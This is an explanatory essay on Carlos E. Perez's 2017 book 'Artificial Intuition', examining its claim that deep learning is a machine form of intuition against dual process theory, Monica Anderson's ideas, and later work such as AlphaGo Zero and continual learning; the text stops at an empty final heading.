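# Carlos E. Perez's "Artificial Intuition" and the idea of deep learning as intuition

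## What is the book, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Artificial Intuition: The Improbable Deep Learning Revolution* is a book on artificial intelligence by the software developer and blogger Carlos E. Perez, published in December 2017. Perez argues that deep learning, the technique behind most of the progress in AI since about 2012, is a machine form of intuition. On this view, a deep learning system judges the way an experienced person does at a glance, rather than by working through logical steps. In the book's published description, Perez (2017) calls this "an extremely compelling narrative" and offers it as a mental model for thinking about where the technology will lead.

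The thesis joins a distinction from computer science to one from psychology, and a reader needs both.

### Written rules and trained networks

Suppose someone wants a program that can tell whether a photograph shows a dog. In logic-based AI, the older approach, programmers write down symbols and rules, and the machine draws inferences from them. One rule might be that an animal with four legs, fur, a tail and a long muzzle is a dog. This rule would miss a dog asleep on a sofa with only two legs visible, or a pug, which has hardly any muzzle, and it would count a fox as a dog. The programmer would also need rules for finding a leg in the photograph, because the program receives only a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point.

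Krishna and Kusupati (2023) make the same point in a University of Washington lecture. A programmer can write out a method for sorting a list of numbers, but there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm" for recognising a cat. Their slides sketch one attempt that finds edges and then corners, with a question mark for the next step.

Deep learning means training neural networks, made of many layers of simple calculating units, by adjusting their numerical weights until their outputs fit examples or earn reward. For photographs, people supply the examples. Google's course *Image Classification* describes how developers choose the classes they care about and train a model on labelled photos. A photo enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces a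 score for a class such as "dog".

The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. At each step of training, the computer compares the score with the label, uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*E*/∂*w*), where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. If raising a weight would raise the error, the computer lowers it a little. After enough photographs, the network can usually classify pictures that were not in its training set. Nobody has written a rule about muzzles, and one would be hard to find in the trained network because its skill is spread across a very large number of weights that mean little individually.

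The older approach, writing explicit rules, was a natural place to start for problems that people already solve by explicit inference. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, planned to use philosophical logic to formalise common-sense reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, three of the researchers who did most to develop deep learning, distinguish the two approaches much as Perez does. Their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, describes a logic-inspired tradition that treats sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and a brain-inspired one that puts learning from data first. By their account, people still design the rule for changing a neural network's connections, but they no longer write its knowledge by hand.

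### Fast and slow thinking

The psychology comes from dual process theory, a family of theories that divides thinking into two kinds. Its best-known populariser is Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics. He describes the two kinds in *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He calls thinking System 1 when it is automatic and quick, takes little or no effort and brings no sense of voluntary control, such as hearing hostility in a voice on the telephone. System 2 is thinking that demands attention and effort, such as multiplying 17 by 24. Most adults can tell immediately, using System 1, that 123 is not the answer. To reach 408, they have to recall a method from school, carry out its steps in order and remember the intermediate results.

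Kahneman's System 1 includes both inborn reactions and skills that become effortless through long practice, such as reading words on a billboard, driving on an empty road and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. Deep learning can be compared to System 1 because a trained network's quick judgments also depend on many earlier examples. Perez had already paired deep learning with intuition and older AI with logic in a February 2017 essay, which drew on the AI researcher Monica Anderson.

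Perez's description of the book is a little loose about the psychology, however. He credits Kahneman with introducing the idea that the brain has two kinds of "thinking machinery", but Kahneman takes the terms System 1 and System 2 from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and writes that the field had studied the two modes for several decades. Kahneman also insists that the systems are "fictitious characters", a convenient shorthand, and that neither is located in any one part of the brain. So when Perez likens deep learning to System 1, he is comparing it with a way of describing thought. Kahneman offers no mechanism that an engineer could compare with a neural network.

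### Perez and his two books of 2017

The author's note in KDnuggets' reprint of *Deep Learning, Artificial Intuition and the Quest for AGI* (2017), the February essay, describes Perez as a software developer who was then writing a book about "Design Patterns for Deep Learning". He blogs under the name Intuition Machine. According to an online profile, me.sh's *Carlos Perez*, he has worked in software architecture since 1993, spent time at IBM, holds a master's degree in computer science from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and studied physics early on. The profile is promotional and names no sources, so these details may be unreliable.

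The Kindle edition of Perez's *Artificial Intuition* appeared on 15 December 2017 and runs to 459 pages. The paperback, at 396 pages, followed on 15 January 2018. A computer-generated voice narrates the audiobook, and Perez used deep learning to make the images on the cover.

*Artificial Intuition* came out exactly eight weeks after the Kindle edition of Perez's *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* (2017), a 369-page work for business readers published on 20 October. In text accompanying a bookseller's listing of the later paperback, Perez (2018) calls *Artificial Intuition* a "spin-off" of the Playbook for a much wider audience, closer to popular science and without practical advice. By his own account, it is also the less cautious book. He wrote it because he had plenty of ideas that were "either too general or too speculative" for a business book, whose author has to manage expectations.

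The same listing gives W. W. Norton as the publisher, which looks like a mistake. At least one other bookseller prints *Artificial Intuition* to order, and Perez had published the paperback of *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* (2017) through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service. He probably published both books himself.

Half of the section titles in *Artificial Intuition* (2017) also appear in Perez's earlier book, *The Deep Learning AI Playbook*, according to the full contents lists on his web pages for the two books. *Artificial Intuition* has 70 titled sections, not counting one headed "Summary", and 35 of them have the same title as a section of the Playbook. Five more differ by about a word: for example, "Legacy Bias" became "Human Legacy Bias", and "Limits of Rational Thought" became "Limits of Rationality".

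Both books end with a chapter 11 called "Human Compatible AI", which has the same six sections in the same order. The last section starts 15 pages after the first in the Playbook and 16 pages after it in *Artificial Intuition*. Shared titles don't prove that the text is the same, but the similar page counts make it more likely. It would be surprising if Perez had rewritten the chapter from scratch in eight weeks and come within a page of the old length.

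Perez cut a chapter called "The Deep Learning Canvas", with its case studies, and sections on technical debt, user-interface design and hiring. He also added material, but the intuition thesis was at least partly in the Playbook already. Its third chapter, the 33-page "Intuition and Cognitive Bias", had a section called "Artificial Intuition". Perez expanded that chapter into two and moved the idea from a chapter of a business book to the title of a general one.

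### The eleven chapters

The page numbers below follow the contents list of *Artificial Intuition*, which has shorter pagination than either the Kindle edition or the paperback.

| Subject | Chapters | Pages | Sections | Same title in *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise of deep learning | 1–2 | 14–58 | 12 | 3 |
| Human cognition and artificial intuition | 3–4 | 59–104 | 10 | 4 |
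| Uncertainty and the limits of deep learning | 5 | 105–155 | 10 | 7 |
| Physics and complexity | 6 | 156–202 | 9 | 0 |
| Business and knowledge work | 7–8 | 203–239 | 10 | 6 |
| Context, conversation and self-awareness | 9–10 | 240–303 | 13 | 9 |
| Jobs, regulation and "provably beneficial" AI | 11 | 304 onward | 6 | 6 |

Perez presents his thesis mainly in chapters 3 and 4, which take up 46 pages. That is about a seventh of the book, and one page less than he gives to physics and complexity. A seventh is a low estimate, because the theme returns later, most plainly in a five-page section of chapter 10 called "Coordinating Rationality and Intuition". Still, a reader who buys the book for the idea in its title will find that most of it covers other topics.

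The first two chapters introduce the field, with sections ranging from "What is Deep Learning?" and "Explaining to a Five Year Old" to computer hardware, self-driving machines and machine-made art. One section, "Tribes of Artificial Intelligence", shares its title with part of *The Deep Learning A.I. Playbook*, where Perez sorts the branches of AI into an evolutionary tree. According to a summary by the blogger Honza Tyl (2017), Perez likens the hand-written rules of symbolic AI to plants, statistical methods that adapt to data to reptiles, and deep learning, from 2012, to mammals. The analogy is vivid but biased, because it presents the newest branch as the most advanced without comparing what the branches can do.

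Chapter 3, "Our Cognitive Stack", is about people, with sections on the variety of human intelligences, "Learning using Intuition" and "Natural Stupidity". Chapter 4, "Artificial Intuition", moves to machines, and its section titles read like the steps of an argument. They run from "Limits of Rationality", through a seven-page section with the same name as the book and another on the characteristics of artificial intuition, to "Intuition Demolishes Logic". That last title is a much stronger claim than the published description, in which Perez only "frames" deep learning as a kind of intuition. A reader can accept that deep learning resembles intuition and still think that logic has many uses.

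Chapter 5, "Uncertain Reality", is the longest, at 51 pages. It has sections on probability and causality, on "Cargo Cult Science and Alchemy", and on stochastic gradient descent, which is the weight-shifting procedure from the dog example run on small random batches of pictures. "Deep Learning Limitations" takes up six pages. The chapter ends with three pages on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks.

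No section in chapter 6, "The Learning Universe", shares a title with anything in the Playbook, and Perez may well have put the ideas he thought too speculative for business readers here. The topics are far from Kahneman's work. The sections include "The Holographic Principle" (in physics, the conjecture that a surface can encode everything about the volume it encloses), "Imaginary Numbers", "Chaos and Entanglement", "Sand Piles" and "The Origins of Life and Learning".

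Perez offered the book as popular science, but some business material remains. All four sections of chapter 7, "Capitalism in the Age of Intelligence", share their titles with sections in the Playbook, among them "Levels of Automation" and "The Responsive Corporation". Chapter 8, "Knowledge Creation", is about how people work, with sections on productivity, data and the Agile Manifesto, a statement of principles that a group of programmers wrote in 2001.

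Chapters 9 and 10 return to how machines might learn and communicate. Chapter 9 has sections on generalisation and on "The Spectrum of Embodied Learning". Chapter 10, "Conversational Cognition", has eight pages on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It then moves on to "Machine Self-Awareness" and "The Strange Loop", a phrase the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter uses for the way a mind refers back to itself.

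The final chapter, which matches the Playbook section for section, is about living with such machines. It starts with "Jobs that are Safe", then covers responsibility for decisions, AI regulation and "Provably Beneficial AI". The last phrase is associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines designed to guarantee that they serve human interests.

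## What does it mean to call deep learning intuition?

Perez makes his case briefly in the February 2017 essay that KDnuggets reprinted. Put in order, it runs:

1. Human thinking has an intuitive kind and a logical kind.
2. Logic-based AI modelled the logical kind.
3. Deep networks behave like the intuitive kind.
4. So deep learning is artificial intuition.

The claim about human thinking comes from dual process theory, and the claim about logic-based AI is close to McCarthy's aim. Perez offers less support for the claim about deep networks. He writes that they show "behavior that appears biological" although they contain nothing biological, and that humanity "luckily stumbled upon" artificial intuition by building them. He thus goes from saying that the networks behave like something biological to saying that they are artificial intuition. This step matters because he offers the idea as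 a guide to where the technology will lead, not just as a handy picture.

### An answer without a reason

Suppose the network from the dog example has three labels, and for one photograph its last layer gives "dog" a score of 2, "fox" 1 and "cat" 0. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. *e*² is about 7.39, *e*¹ is about 2.72 and *e*⁰ is 1, so the total is about 11.11. "Dog" therefore gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67, "fox" gets 0.24 and "cat" 0.09. The network's output includes an answer and a confidence, but not a reason for the answer.

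A column in the trade magazine KMWorld, also called *Artificial Intuition*, describes human intuition in a way that fits this case well. Someone might sense that a new acquaintance is a vegetarian. The judgment counts as an intuition if the person can't say exactly what led to it but feels it is more than a guess. If pressed, the person may answer "nothing in particular", which, according to the column, can mean there were too many small cues to list. The network's score for "dog" is also the sum of many small contributions.

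The 0.67 is weaker than a person's sense of being right, though. If every score doubled, to 4, 2 and 0, the ranking would stay the same but the figure for "dog" would rise to 0.87. Developers have to check the network against many labelled photos before they can treat 0.67 as a two-in-three chance. Softmax also has to divide a total of 1 among the labels on the list, so a photo of a teapot would come out as some mixture of dog, fox and cat.

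Falchi, a computer scientist at the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR, gives a better argument for the comparison than Perez does. He starts from a remark by Herbert Simon, who won the Turing Award and a Nobel prize: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman's example is a small child who points and says "doggie" without knowing what the clues were. If Simon is right, a network that recognises dogs has a form of intuition by definition, and nobody needs to argue from resemblance. But this definition of intuition is narrow. It covers the child and the doctor who recognises a disease from a face, but it's less clear that it covers a mathematician's hunch that an unproved statement is true.

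Falchi also draws practical advice from the idea. In 2009 Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist with much more faith in expert intuition, agreed that people can trust it only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice in it. Falchi applies both conditions to deep learning, where practice means a large training set that represents the situations in which the network will be used. This advice is sound, but it is also standard in statistics and doesn't depend on the idea of intuition.

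### Monica Anderson's version

Perez took the phrase from Monica Anderson, founder of the San Francisco company Syntience. Five years before Perez's essay, Kuszewski (2012), in *I, Robopsychologist, Part 2*, described Anderson's "artificial intuition" as a language-understanding program that worked out meanings from the text alone, without a dictionary or pre-programmed rules. Kuszewski also connected it to psychology, writing that most AI researchers relied on System 2 and that Anderson was trying to give machines System 1.

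Kuszewski worked for Syntience, so her claim that nobody else had succeeded at this is partly advertising. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the claim because, as Perez notes, Anderson kept the details of her strategy private to protect her intellectual property.

Perez also reports that Anderson recognised deep learning as an alternative approach to artificial intuition. So the phrase, the link to System 1 and at least part of the link to deep learning predate Perez. He mostly changed the emphasis, treating deep learning as the main case and the only artificial intuition "that has been shown to work very well".

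More broadly, Anderson criticizes reductionism, the habit of solving a problem by breaking it into simple parts and building a model from them. In *Experimental Epistemology*, an essay on her blog, she points out that somebody has to simplify a messy situation before anyone can apply an equation to it. For instance, a physicist who wants to know where a ball will land ignores its colour and the thrower's name. Anderson calls this step "Epistemic Reduction" and wants AI researchers to concentrate on getting machines to do it by themselves.

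That is a good description of what training achieves in the dog example, where nobody tells the network which features of the photo to ignore. Anderson's slogan that "Machine Learning is not Scientific" is much harder to accept. Researchers measure error rates and run controlled comparisons between networks, which is ordinary science even when they have no equation for understanding. Anderson hadn't softened her position by May 2025, when she published a post in *Zeroth Principles of AI* subtitled "Holism Will Dominate The 21st Century".

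### Seven traits of reductionist methods

Perez's essay lists seven traits that Anderson attributes to reductionist methods. If deep learning is the alternative to those methods, a trained network should lack most of these traits.

| Trait | What it asks for | Does a trained photo classifier have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The best possible answer | No. Training reduces the error but doesn't guarantee the best answer for a given photo |
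| Completeness | All the answers | Partly. The network scores every label on its list and nothing else |
| Repeatability | The same result under the same conditions | Yes, as long as its weights stay fixed |
| Timeliness | A result in bounded time | Yes. Every photo of a given size takes the same amount of arithmetic |
| Parsimony | The simplest theory that fully explains the data | No. The network uses a very large number of weights |
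| Transparency | An understanding of how the result came about | Partly. Engineers can inspect every calculation, but few mean anything alone |
| Scrutability | An understanding of the result itself | Partly. "Dog, 0.67" is easy to read and hard to account for |

A trained network is clearly more repeatable than human intuition. It produces the same three numbers for the same photo today and next year, apart from rounding, and few human experts are that consistent. Training is less repeatable, since two runs from different random weights produce two different networks. A chatbot's answers can also vary, but only because its operators have it choose words partly at random.

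Bounded time describes the network better than it describes some logic-based AI. The photo classifier always finishes, but a program that searches for proofs in first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all" and "some", can run forever on a statement that doesn't follow from its premises.

Anderson has a stronger case on parsimony. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often understand what they predict, in the sense that they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities. But he finds this understanding "only weakly unifying" and not explicitly reductive, well short of the scientific ideal of a compact theory. Perez, however, doesn't want to give up parsimony altogether. He asks for the simplest mechanisms that can produce complex behaviour, and compares this to parsimony himself.

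Deep learning is opaque in much the way intuition is, but the likeness is limited. Falchi quotes Simon's observation that people have no access to the processes by which they recognise a familiar face. He thinks the same holds for deep learning, because engineers can follow the flow of information without understanding it. But engineers can also record every number in a network, change one and run it again, which nobody can do with a person's intuition.

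So the seven traits don't separate deep learning from logic very well. The photo classifier most clearly lacks a short explanation of its answer, and this lack is also what makes it look most like intuition.

### "Model-free" and "localized models"

Anderson calls her alternative to reductionism "model-free". (In reinforcement learning, the term instead means learning to act without predicting how the environment will respond.) As Perez explains it, she wants to build intelligence out of unintelligent components, because a designer who starts with intelligent components still has to work out how to build those.

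Perez then lists 16 mechanisms that he speculates she is exploring. Table lookup, mindless copying and remembering failures are suitably unintelligent, but learning, abstraction and discovery are among the abilities a theory of intelligence has to explain. By Anderson's own standard, using them as mechanisms would leave the same problem to solve at a lower level. Freeborn's account also fits the label poorly, since he thinks a successful network does contain a model, although no programmer wrote it.

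Perez prefers the term "localized models". He wants each component to act only on local information, with the behaviour of the whole emerging from many such interactions. Conway's Game of Life is a simple example, in which each cell in a grid switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. This rule produces shapes that travel across the grid, although no cell holds any information about them.

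Deep learning breaks the local rule, as Perez admits. In training, he writes, it "requires global knowledge that gets back-propagated to its constituents". The smallest possible case shows why. Let an input *x* pass through a weight *w*₁ and then a weight *w*₂, so that the output is *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x*. If the correct output is *t* and the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², then

∂*E*/∂*w*₁ = (*y* − *t*) · *w*₂ · *x*.

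Updating *w*₁ requires *x*, which is available at that connection, but it also requires the final error, *y* − *t*, and the later weight *w*₂, which backpropagation supplies. After training, this is no longer a problem because each unit uses only the numbers that reach it. Perez expected "Modular Deep Learning" systems to relax the requirement during training too, but his one working example of artificial intuition didn't yet meet his own condition for how such a system should learn.

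### Kahneman's remark, and what similar behaviour can show

The best-known support for the comparison came from Kahneman, a month before Perez's essay. *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI* (Leaf, 2017) reports a January 2017 talk in which he discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a leading Go champion the previous March. Kahneman called Go "a game of intuition", said rules play less of a role in it than in chess, and remarked that AI "seems to be mimicking intuitive skills in System 1". He found this striking because logic is much easier to program than intuition.

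Daniel Kahneman, who wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, saw the same likeness, which helps Perez's case. But Kahneman said "mimicking", which describes behaviour, and his example, AlphaGo, wasn't purely deep learning because it combined deep networks with search.

Two systems can give the same answers by different means. One person may remember that 17 × 24 is 408 and another may work it out, and a listener who hears only "408" can't tell which they did. In *Two of What*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) apply a similar distinction to dual process theories. The computational level covers which inputs lead to which outputs, and the algorithmic level covers the processes in between. Perez's evidence is nearly all about inputs and outputs, so it can't establish that a network and an experienced person reach their judgments in the same way.

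*Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke et al., 2026) makes the comparison more carefully. It likens language models to System 1 because they are fast, associative and fluent, and have no mechanism for correcting themselves, but it presents this as a metaphor, not as a description of what happens inside the models. Perez's claim is safe if he also means it as a metaphor. But he writes of stumbling upon artificial intuition, as if it already existed to be found, which suggests that he often means more than a metaphor.

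### Are there two systems at all?

Deep learning can resemble System 1 only if human thought divides into two kinds. Psychologists have disputed that division for years, mainly because the traits that supposedly occur together often don't.

The traits used to distinguish System 1 from System 2 don't always occur together. System 1 is supposed to be unconscious, effortless, unintentional and beyond control, and System 2 the opposite. A skilled typist, for example, hits the keys without conscious attention but never starts typing by accident. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5). They can't prevent the thought, but it comes only to people who intend to solve the puzzle. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a post by Kaj Sotala on the forum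 LessWrong, retells both examples from work by the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh.

Six either-or traits allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, as *Dual Process Theory* (2022) points out, and only two of them are the pure types. Melnikoff and Bargh argue in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that nobody has shown the usual traits to be correlated and that psychologists should abandon the two-type scheme.

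In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), the main defence of dual-process theory, Evans and Stanovich concede a good deal. They no longer use the terms System 1 and System 2, although Stanovich introduced them, because "System 1" is really a set of different systems. They speak instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and define Type 2 processes as those that rely on working memory, the small store that holds intermediate results, and support hypothetical thinking, in which a person imagines a situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processes run by themselves and don't need working memory. These processes are typically fast, unconscious and prone to error, but those features don't define them. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that Type 1 always causes the biases and Type 2 always gives the correct answers.

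In 2018 both of them joined Gordon Pennycook and two other psychologists in a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh, arguing that the critics had attacked an outdated theory. In their rejoinder, Melnikoff and Bargh quoted four passages in which members of that group had described the types by lists of correlated traits. They also objected that a defining feature has no predictive value if it doesn't correlate with anything else.

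The quotations are embarrassing, but they don't refute the 2013 position, which always allowed for imperfect correlations. The point about prediction is stronger, because anyone who uses the theory relies mostly on the correlates. The dispute is still open. In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) call dual processing one of the most influential theories in cognitive psychology and also describe the rival view that intuition and deliberation follow the same rules. One brain-imaging study they cite found common networks active whether people judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately.

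The dog network fits the narrow definition of Type 1 quite well. It runs automatically, stores no intermediate result to come back to, and doesn't work out what the photo would look like if the animwere a fox. But a thermostat also meets those conditions. Evans and Stanovich use Type 1 for anything that doesn't qualify as Type 2, so to call a network Type 1 is mostly to say what it can't do. The features that make the comparison with intuition vivid, such as speed and the lack of reasons, are no longer part of the defenders' definition.

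The contrast between intuition and logic has also weakened. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), in a more recent version of the theory, some logical intuitions count as Type 1. This is plausible, since most people who are told that all the shops are shut on Sunday and that today is Sunday know without working it out that the shops are shut today. So even if deep learning resembles Type 1 thinking, it may still involve logic.

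Perez could rely on a weaker premise, that people often judge well from experience without being able to give their reasons. Both sides in the dispute can accept this. It supports a loose comparison with deep learning, but not the neater story that the mind has two halves and AI researchers built the logical one first.

### Hidden bias

The KMWorld columnist at first dismissed the phrase "artificial intuition" because intuition is "often such a terrible guide". Many racists, for example, have found racism intuitively obvious. We can't check the reason for a judgment if it is never stated, whether the judgment comes from a person or a network. If most of the dogs in the training photos stand on grass, a network may learn to give weight to the grass. We can't tell from its score of 0.67 for "dog" whether the score depends on the animal or the grass.

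If anything, this objection makes the comparison more useful, because people already know that a confident hunch can hide a prejudice. But it does count against any suggestion that intuition is simply better than logic, a reading Perez invites with the section title "Intuition Demolishes Logic".

### Perez's revision of 2020

In October 2020 Perez changed his account of the mind. System 2, he now held, is only System 1 being reflective.

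Sotala's post shows how this might work. To multiply 17 by 24, a person may notice more or less automatically that 10 × 24 is 240. They hold the 240 in working memory, find 7 × 24 = 168 by similar small steps, and add the two to get 408. Each step is quick and intuitive, and the slow, deliberate thinking is largely a matter of chaining them together. But Sotala also includes parts specific to Type 2, such as working memory and the rules for using its contents. Perez's "only" leaves these out, and it's hard to see what would chain the steps together without them.

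The revision drops the premise that human thinking comes in two separate kinds. If all thinking is fundamentally System 1, then logical thought is something people do with intuition, and logic-based AI did not model a different kind of thinking from the one deep learning resembles. At most, it copied the written form of careful thinking. The name "artificial intuition" also loses some of its point, because likening deep learning to System 1 no longer distinguishes it from anything.

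Perez seems to have kept adjusting the scheme. *What Artificial Intuition Gets Right* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor BRIK64, credits him with a "Quaternion Process Theory" that adds a second axis to Kahneman's two systems, though a vendor's summary is weak evidence for what the theory involves.

The 2020 version goes further than the 2017 original, which matched deep learning only to the intuitive half of the mind. Under the original, engineers might still have had to build the logical half by other means. If System 2 is only reflective System 1, they may not need a separate logical machine, just a way to make a network work over its own intermediate results, as reasoning models now do when they write out their steps.

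## What route to general intelligence does the idea suggest?

In February 2017 Perez expected AGI to develop from the mechanisms of intuition. He agreed with Anderson that the classical approaches were all but broken. In the essay that KDnuggets reprinted, he also expected progress to come from experiment, with theory following later. He thought existing mathematics was poorly suited to dealing with time, the collective behaviour of many interacting parts and reasoning about reasoning. Researchers could wait for better mathematics or "soldier on" without it, and he clearly favoured the second option.

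That expectation has held up. Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), credits the field's most eye-catching advances to experiment and engineering, and leaves a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning to the future. But one of its examples is Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching through moves. Practice was ahead of theory there too, so this is only a weak argument for intuition in particular.

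### One accidental discovery away

Perez illustrates his forecast with a "spaceship" from Conway's Game of Life, a shape that travels across the grid. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. All other cells are off. The smallest spaceship has five cells, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal.

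Perez suggests that researchers may already have all the building blocks for AGI and only need to happen on the right arrangement, or they may still lack some mechanism. Either way, he writes, "We may just be an accidental discovery away from achieving AGI."

The analogy fits only one of those possibilities. A spaceship is a new arrangement under an old rule, so it can't illustrate a missing mechanism. Perez also overstates the mystery when he writes that we can't understand why the shape behaves as it does, since anyone can follow it through four steps with a pencil. But nobody has a general shortcut for predicting what a pattern will do. People have built working computers inside the game, so no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, and often the only way to find out is to run it.

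That is a fair point about neural networks too. But "may be one discovery away" is too vague to be much use as a forecast, because it is compatible with AGI arriving in 2018 or in 2100. Perez's list of what deep learning still lacked is much easier to check.

### The missing abilities

Perez thought researchers did not yet have the building blocks for domain adaptation, transfer learning, continual learning and multitask learning, and did not understand unsupervised learning well.

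Unsupervised learning, which means learning from data that nobody has labelled, has changed the most. Perez equates it with predictive learning, and prediction worked. A language model learns by backpropagation to guess the next word of a text, so the text supplies its own labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model this way on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Backpropagation was decades old by then, so the building block already existed, which is one of the outcomes Perez allowed for.

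Multitask learning came with it. DeepSeek reports results on 20 benchmarks for R1, a single network it built on that base. The benchmarks include competition mathematics, programming, graduate-level science and Chinese reading.

Transfer means using what a network learned on one task to do better on another. R1 is an example, since its training in mathematics started from a network that had learned to predict web text. There is less evidence of transfer in networks that learn tasks one after another. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, finds that researchers rarely report whether earlier knowledge speeds up later learning, and even more rarely try to improve this kind of transfer.

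In domain adaptation, a network trained on one kind of material, such as news, has to handle another, such as legal documents. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple way to do this by raising the learning rate again and mixing a little of the old data into the new. Models of up to 10 billion weights trained this way learned the new text and lost almost nothing on the old. Salatiello (2026) is more pessimistic in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writing that current systems typically still struggle with data unlike their training data. However, the studies he cites for this date from 2020 to 2024, so they are limited evidence about the models of late 2026.

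Continual learning is the item on Perez's list that has held up best. If the developers of the dog network trained it for another month only on birds, each update would improve its scores on birds but also shift weights that the dog scores depended on, and the network might end up bad at dogs. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Beyond Static Models* calls it "the central obstacle", made worse by the size of language models. Some of the loss is only apparent. Hou and colleagues cite work in which the model had kept the knowledge but lost its alignment with the task, and could recover it. They also describe a shift towards avoiding forgetting, rather than solving it, by storing new knowledge outside the weights, in memory files and libraries of reusable skills.

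### The bet on modular networks

Perez hoped that modular networks would need less global information than backpropagation supplies. Salatiello defines a modular model as one with a router *r* that selects which modules to use for an input *x*, and a function *g* that combines their outputs, so the model computes *g*(*r*(*x*)).

Many large language models now have this form. DeepSeek's base model is a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion (about 5.5%) for each token. So Perez was partly right about the architecture.

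Perez was wrong to expect that modules would reduce the need for backpropagation. As Salatiello points out, a router that only switches modules on or off can't be trained end to end by gradient descent, because there is no smooth change for the procedure to follow. Designers of mixture-of-experts models usually adapt the modules to backpropagation by multiplying each chosen module's output by a score from the router, which lets the final error travel back through both the modules and the router.

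The external memories that Hou and colleagues describe come closer to what Perez wanted. Adding a note to a file can change what a system does later, and it requires no error signal from elsewhere. But Perez was writing about the insides of networks, so he deserves only a little credit for this.

### AlphaGo Zero

The essay hardly discusses where deliberate reasoning would come from. Perez connects logical thought with consciousness, and consciousness with keeping track of cause and effect over time, but he proposes no way to build such reasoning. Later in 2017, DeepMind described a system that produced something like deliberation and improved its own intuition in the process.

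Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, with no human games to copy. It repeats a loop:

1. The network takes in the board and returns a probability *p* for each legal move and a number *v* that rates the player's chances.
2. A search tries out continuations, 1,600 per move in the main training run. At each step it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average rating of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus that starts high for moves the network favours and shrinks as the search revisits them.
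3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one, and plays on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to the search's choices and *v* closer to the actual result.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search starts with the first move but finds a strong reply to it, and visits the three moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times. Dividing by the total of 1,600 gives 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, which become the new targets for *p*. After training on these targets, the network will give the second move a higher probability before any search.

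In symbols, training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π stands for the search's probabilities.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, with and without search.

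| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning 75% of games, or odds of 3 to 1. Search adds 2,130 points. If the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 120,000 games. No one could test the scale that far, but the gap is clearly enormous.

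Even on its own, picking moves with no lookahead, the network rates only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did use search. But much of the network's strength came from search, because it was trained on the results of millions of searches.

A few months earlier, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) had presented a similar loop for the board game Hex and explained it in Kahneman's terms, with the network as the intuitive System 1 and the search as the deliberate System 2. The network learned to imitate a search program and eventually won 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but its guidance helped far more than extra simulations did, since doubling their number in the unguided version raised its win rate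 to only 56%.

This looks much like how a chess master develops, with slow analysis gradually turning into quick judgment. It fits poorly with "intuition, not logic". Falchi describes the original AlphaGo as a collaboration between System 1 and System 2, in which the search makes the final decision. The search also relies on an exact, hand-written statement of the rules of Go, the kind of knowledge that logic-based AI uses well.

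### Two parts or one?

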